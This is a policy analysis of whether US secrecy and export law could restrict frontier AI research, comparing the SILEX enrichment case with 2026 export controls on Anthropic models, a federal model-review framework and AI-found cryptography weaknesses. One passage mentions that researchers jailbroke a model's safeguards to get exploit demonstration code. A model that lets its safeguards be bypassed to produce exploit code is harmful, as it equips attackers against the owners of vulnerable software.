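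The Act could also limit how states regulate AI. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear or other weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may already override such state laws where they cover nuclear weapons. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds for testing, partly because small developers lack the informal contacts with officials that large laboratories have. They also doubt that secrecy is the right tool. If ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, controls on later steps toward a weapon may work better than controls on information.

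### The dispute over a new statute

Existing US law would not let the government classify general AI research, so supporters of secrecy need a new law. They argue that nobody can recall an idea after publication, and that a single discovery could make dangerous models much cheaper to train. They can also cite a case in which secrecy mattered. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. However, the physicists in the United States kept their secret voluntarily and knew which result was dangerous.

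Lawmakers would find it harder to define dangerous AI research than nuclear research, which the law can define partly by physical materials such as enriched uranium. Even if the law exempted research on specific applications, a better training method might improve both a translation program and a dangerous model. A vague statute could make researchers afraid to publish ordinary work, even if Andreessen's worry about "linear algebra being declared a state secret" is far-fetched as a prediction. A list of specific methods would be clearer, but officials would have to keep revising it.

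Ordinary rulemaking is slow. The White House may take up to 90 days to review a major proposal, the public usually gets another 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take 90 more. If the agency needs to collect information from companies, the steps Mark and Scher list for approving that request add up to 268 days. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this. The exemption would let an agency keep up with the technology, but it would also give outsiders fewer chances to find mistakes, and secrecy already limits what they can see.

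Horowitz objects that nuclear secrecy failed, because Soviet spies obtained the design of the bomb. Secrecy did not stop a rival superpower, but it might still have hindered smaller groups. Mark and Scher note that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of anyone else having them, and they suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this. The difficulty of obtaining uranium and plutonium probably contributed more, and Mark and Scher concede that AI development has weaker physical barriers.

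How well secrecy would work depends heavily on how many people would have to keep the secrets. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work. Governments could plausibly monitor a group of that size. But the same authors estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and some of them might rediscover a classified method independently. A new statute would be most useful for secrets that only a few laboratories could find. Courts would be most likely to uphold it if the government had to show why each secret was dangerous.

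## How does a frontier AI lab differ from Silex, and what has Washington used instead?

Suppose a private lab in San Francisco finds a method that cuts the computation needed to train a frontier model by a factor of ten, from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Many more companies and governments can now afford to train one. An official wants to make the method secret before it spreads, and looks to SILEX for guidance.

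The Department of Energy had a fairly easy case in 2001, and restricting a frontier AI lab would be harder in almost every respect. A statute named the subject of the SILEX research, one company owned the process, and few details were public. The company consented, and it needed government licenses to operate in its market anyway. An allied government also cooperated.

### A secret that others could find

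No statute names AI training methods, so the official would first need one from Congress. Drafting it would be hard, partly because nobody can tell immediately which methods matter. A process either enriches uranium or it doesn't, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that many training ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones. The lab might need months of testing to learn whether its method met a legal definition. Congress could borrow from the Atomic Energy Commission's 1972 notice on isotope separation and have labs report a method only once they had shown that it worked at scale, but by then many employees would probably know about it.

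The lab owns its method as clearly as Silex owned its process, but others might soon have it too. Scher cites Barnett's 2025 estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, Nvidia chips made for data centers. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. This scale of research corresponds to around 10²¹ operations in total, and the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would supervise training runs only from ten times that level.

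The estimate reveals little about methods that other labs keep secret, because it relies on accounts that Meta and DeepSeek published of how they built these models. It also counts innovations without measuring how much each one helped. Scher cites research finding that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations depends on the scale of training. Confirming that such a method works takes far more hardware than one server.

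It may be possible to keep some AI methods secret. A few companies probably hold the most valuable ones and already hide them from competitors. Few organizations can test a method at full scale, so if a lab's method improves results only in very large training runs, perhaps a handful of rivals could confirm that it works. A secrecy order would add legal force to a trade secret the lab already protects, much as the restrictions on the SILEX classification guide protected Silex's commercial information.

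Chinese developers' progress weakens this reply. Some estimates put their models only 90 days behind American ones, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). That figure measures the gap in capability, not how quickly methods leak, and Chinese labs have found many of their methods themselves. But secrecy would fail whether a Chinese lab stole the method or worked it out independently. The lab's method might stay secret for months, compared with 25 years for parts of SILEX, and the delay would help only if the government had some use for the time.

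Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it assumes an international agreement, so a secrecy law in one country would presumably achieve much less. AI systems may also eventually do most of the research. They are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

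### Consent, licenses and allies

A frontier AI lab might well consent to secrecy, because it could keep using and profiting from a classified method, as Silex hoped to do. Its customers can use a model without knowing how the lab trained it, just as a reactor operator can buy enriched uranium without knowing how the supplier made it.

The lab's staff would be a bigger problem. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and the US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. If the method became classified, some of the people who invented it could lose the right to work on it. The lab would be more likely to agree if the law offered exemptions for these people and applied equally to its competitors.

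The government had further leverage over SILEX because an enrichment plant needs a federal license. An AI lab needs no federal license to train or sell a model, so it could refuse to cooperate and still release its next product, unless Congress created a licensing system first.

The United States needed Australia's help in 2001 because Silex worked in Sydney. It could restrict a lab in San Francisco without help from any ally. But to keep the lab's method secret for long, it would need cooperation from every country whose researchers might discover it, including China. Friendly governments might not cooperate either. After Washington cut off foreign access to two American models in June 2026, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

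### The export directive of June 2026

The Trump administration has not publicly tried to classify a training method. Its most forceful action against a frontier lab used export controls.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

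The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department has regularly sent such "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but an order against every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

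The letter that ended the controls supports this reading. It said the models no longer needed a license for export, "including deemed export," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which would explain why the order applied to Anthropic's own staff.

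It is less clear that the law fits what happened. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, but the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If so, the order withheld little that a foreign attacker could not get elsewhere.

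Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute, and that this order did not meet that standard. It also trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing them. On the same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, although the government had relied on trade law rather than anything like nuclear secrecy.

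Controlling access to a model is a much narrower step than classifying research. As Anthropic described it, the June order restricted who could use two finished products, and the company could comply by switching them off on its own servers. Nothing in that account suggests that the order stopped Anthropic from publishing research or anyone else from building a similar model. Classification under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, applies to the information itself, no matter who works it out.

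A similar order against the lab in San Francisco would keep foreigners from accessing its new model but would not cover its training method. The Commerce Department might also require a license before the lab shared the unpublished method with foreign nationals, including those among its own researchers. Such a requirement is probably the closest thing to classification that current law allows. But American employees could still discuss the method with one another, and export rules generally exempt information that is already public.

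### A review system with unpublished rules

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

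OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to the framework at the White House on 4 August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration chose not to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

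Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed sources, who told Nolan that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either term. It apparently excludes models with published weights, although these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. While the government reviews a model, the developer's own employees may have only limited access to it.

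Critics doubt that the system is voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime." *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. A company that refuses such a request knows the Commerce Department can send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to run the process in public view.

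The review would probably miss the San Francisco lab's discovery, because officials test what a model can do, not how cheaply the lab trained it. If the lab used its method to build a model with familiar abilities, the tests might show nothing unusual, even though the method would let many others build similar models.

The public also knows less about this system than it did about the SILEX decision. The 2001 notice gave few details, but it cited a published rule that set out who could decide and how.

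### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The nearest parallel to SILEX so far concerns cryptography rather than AI training methods. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

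Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed a new and valid discovery affecting algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. The two governments were therefore treating their own communications about the discovery as classified, but that would not by itself make the companies' research classified.

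There is no public evidence of a legal order. The joint statement mentions none, and VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the labs to pause the work. The sources in the Reuters story also described a request from the NSA. They said Anthropic had held back such research since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November.

The NSA is now considering stricter rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Existing classification law would not help the NSA with private cryptography research any more than it would with AI training methods.

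In 2001 the owners consented to secrecy, but the Secretary of Energy also had statutory power to bind the American partner without that consent. In 2026 the labs' agreement seems to have been the only basis for keeping their methods secret. The labs could, at least formally, withdraw it, and it does not bind a university researcher who finds the same weaknesses. There was also no single owner, since two companies had made discoveries of this kind within months of each other.

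The labs were also less content than Silex appears to have been. Altman said the government was right to decide how companies handle research into code-breaking, but the joint statement cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Geo News's sources said the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers, and one said some non-American cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work. No report mentions a threat against the companies, though the June directive may have made the NSA's request harder to refuse.

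Temporary secrecy suits these weaknesses better than the San Francisco lab's method. Engineers can replace the vulnerable algorithms with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Attackers might still decrypt old messages they had recorded, but the weaknesses would lose much of their value. A cheaper way to train frontier models would remain useful to anyone who learned it, so officials would have no obvious date for releasing it.
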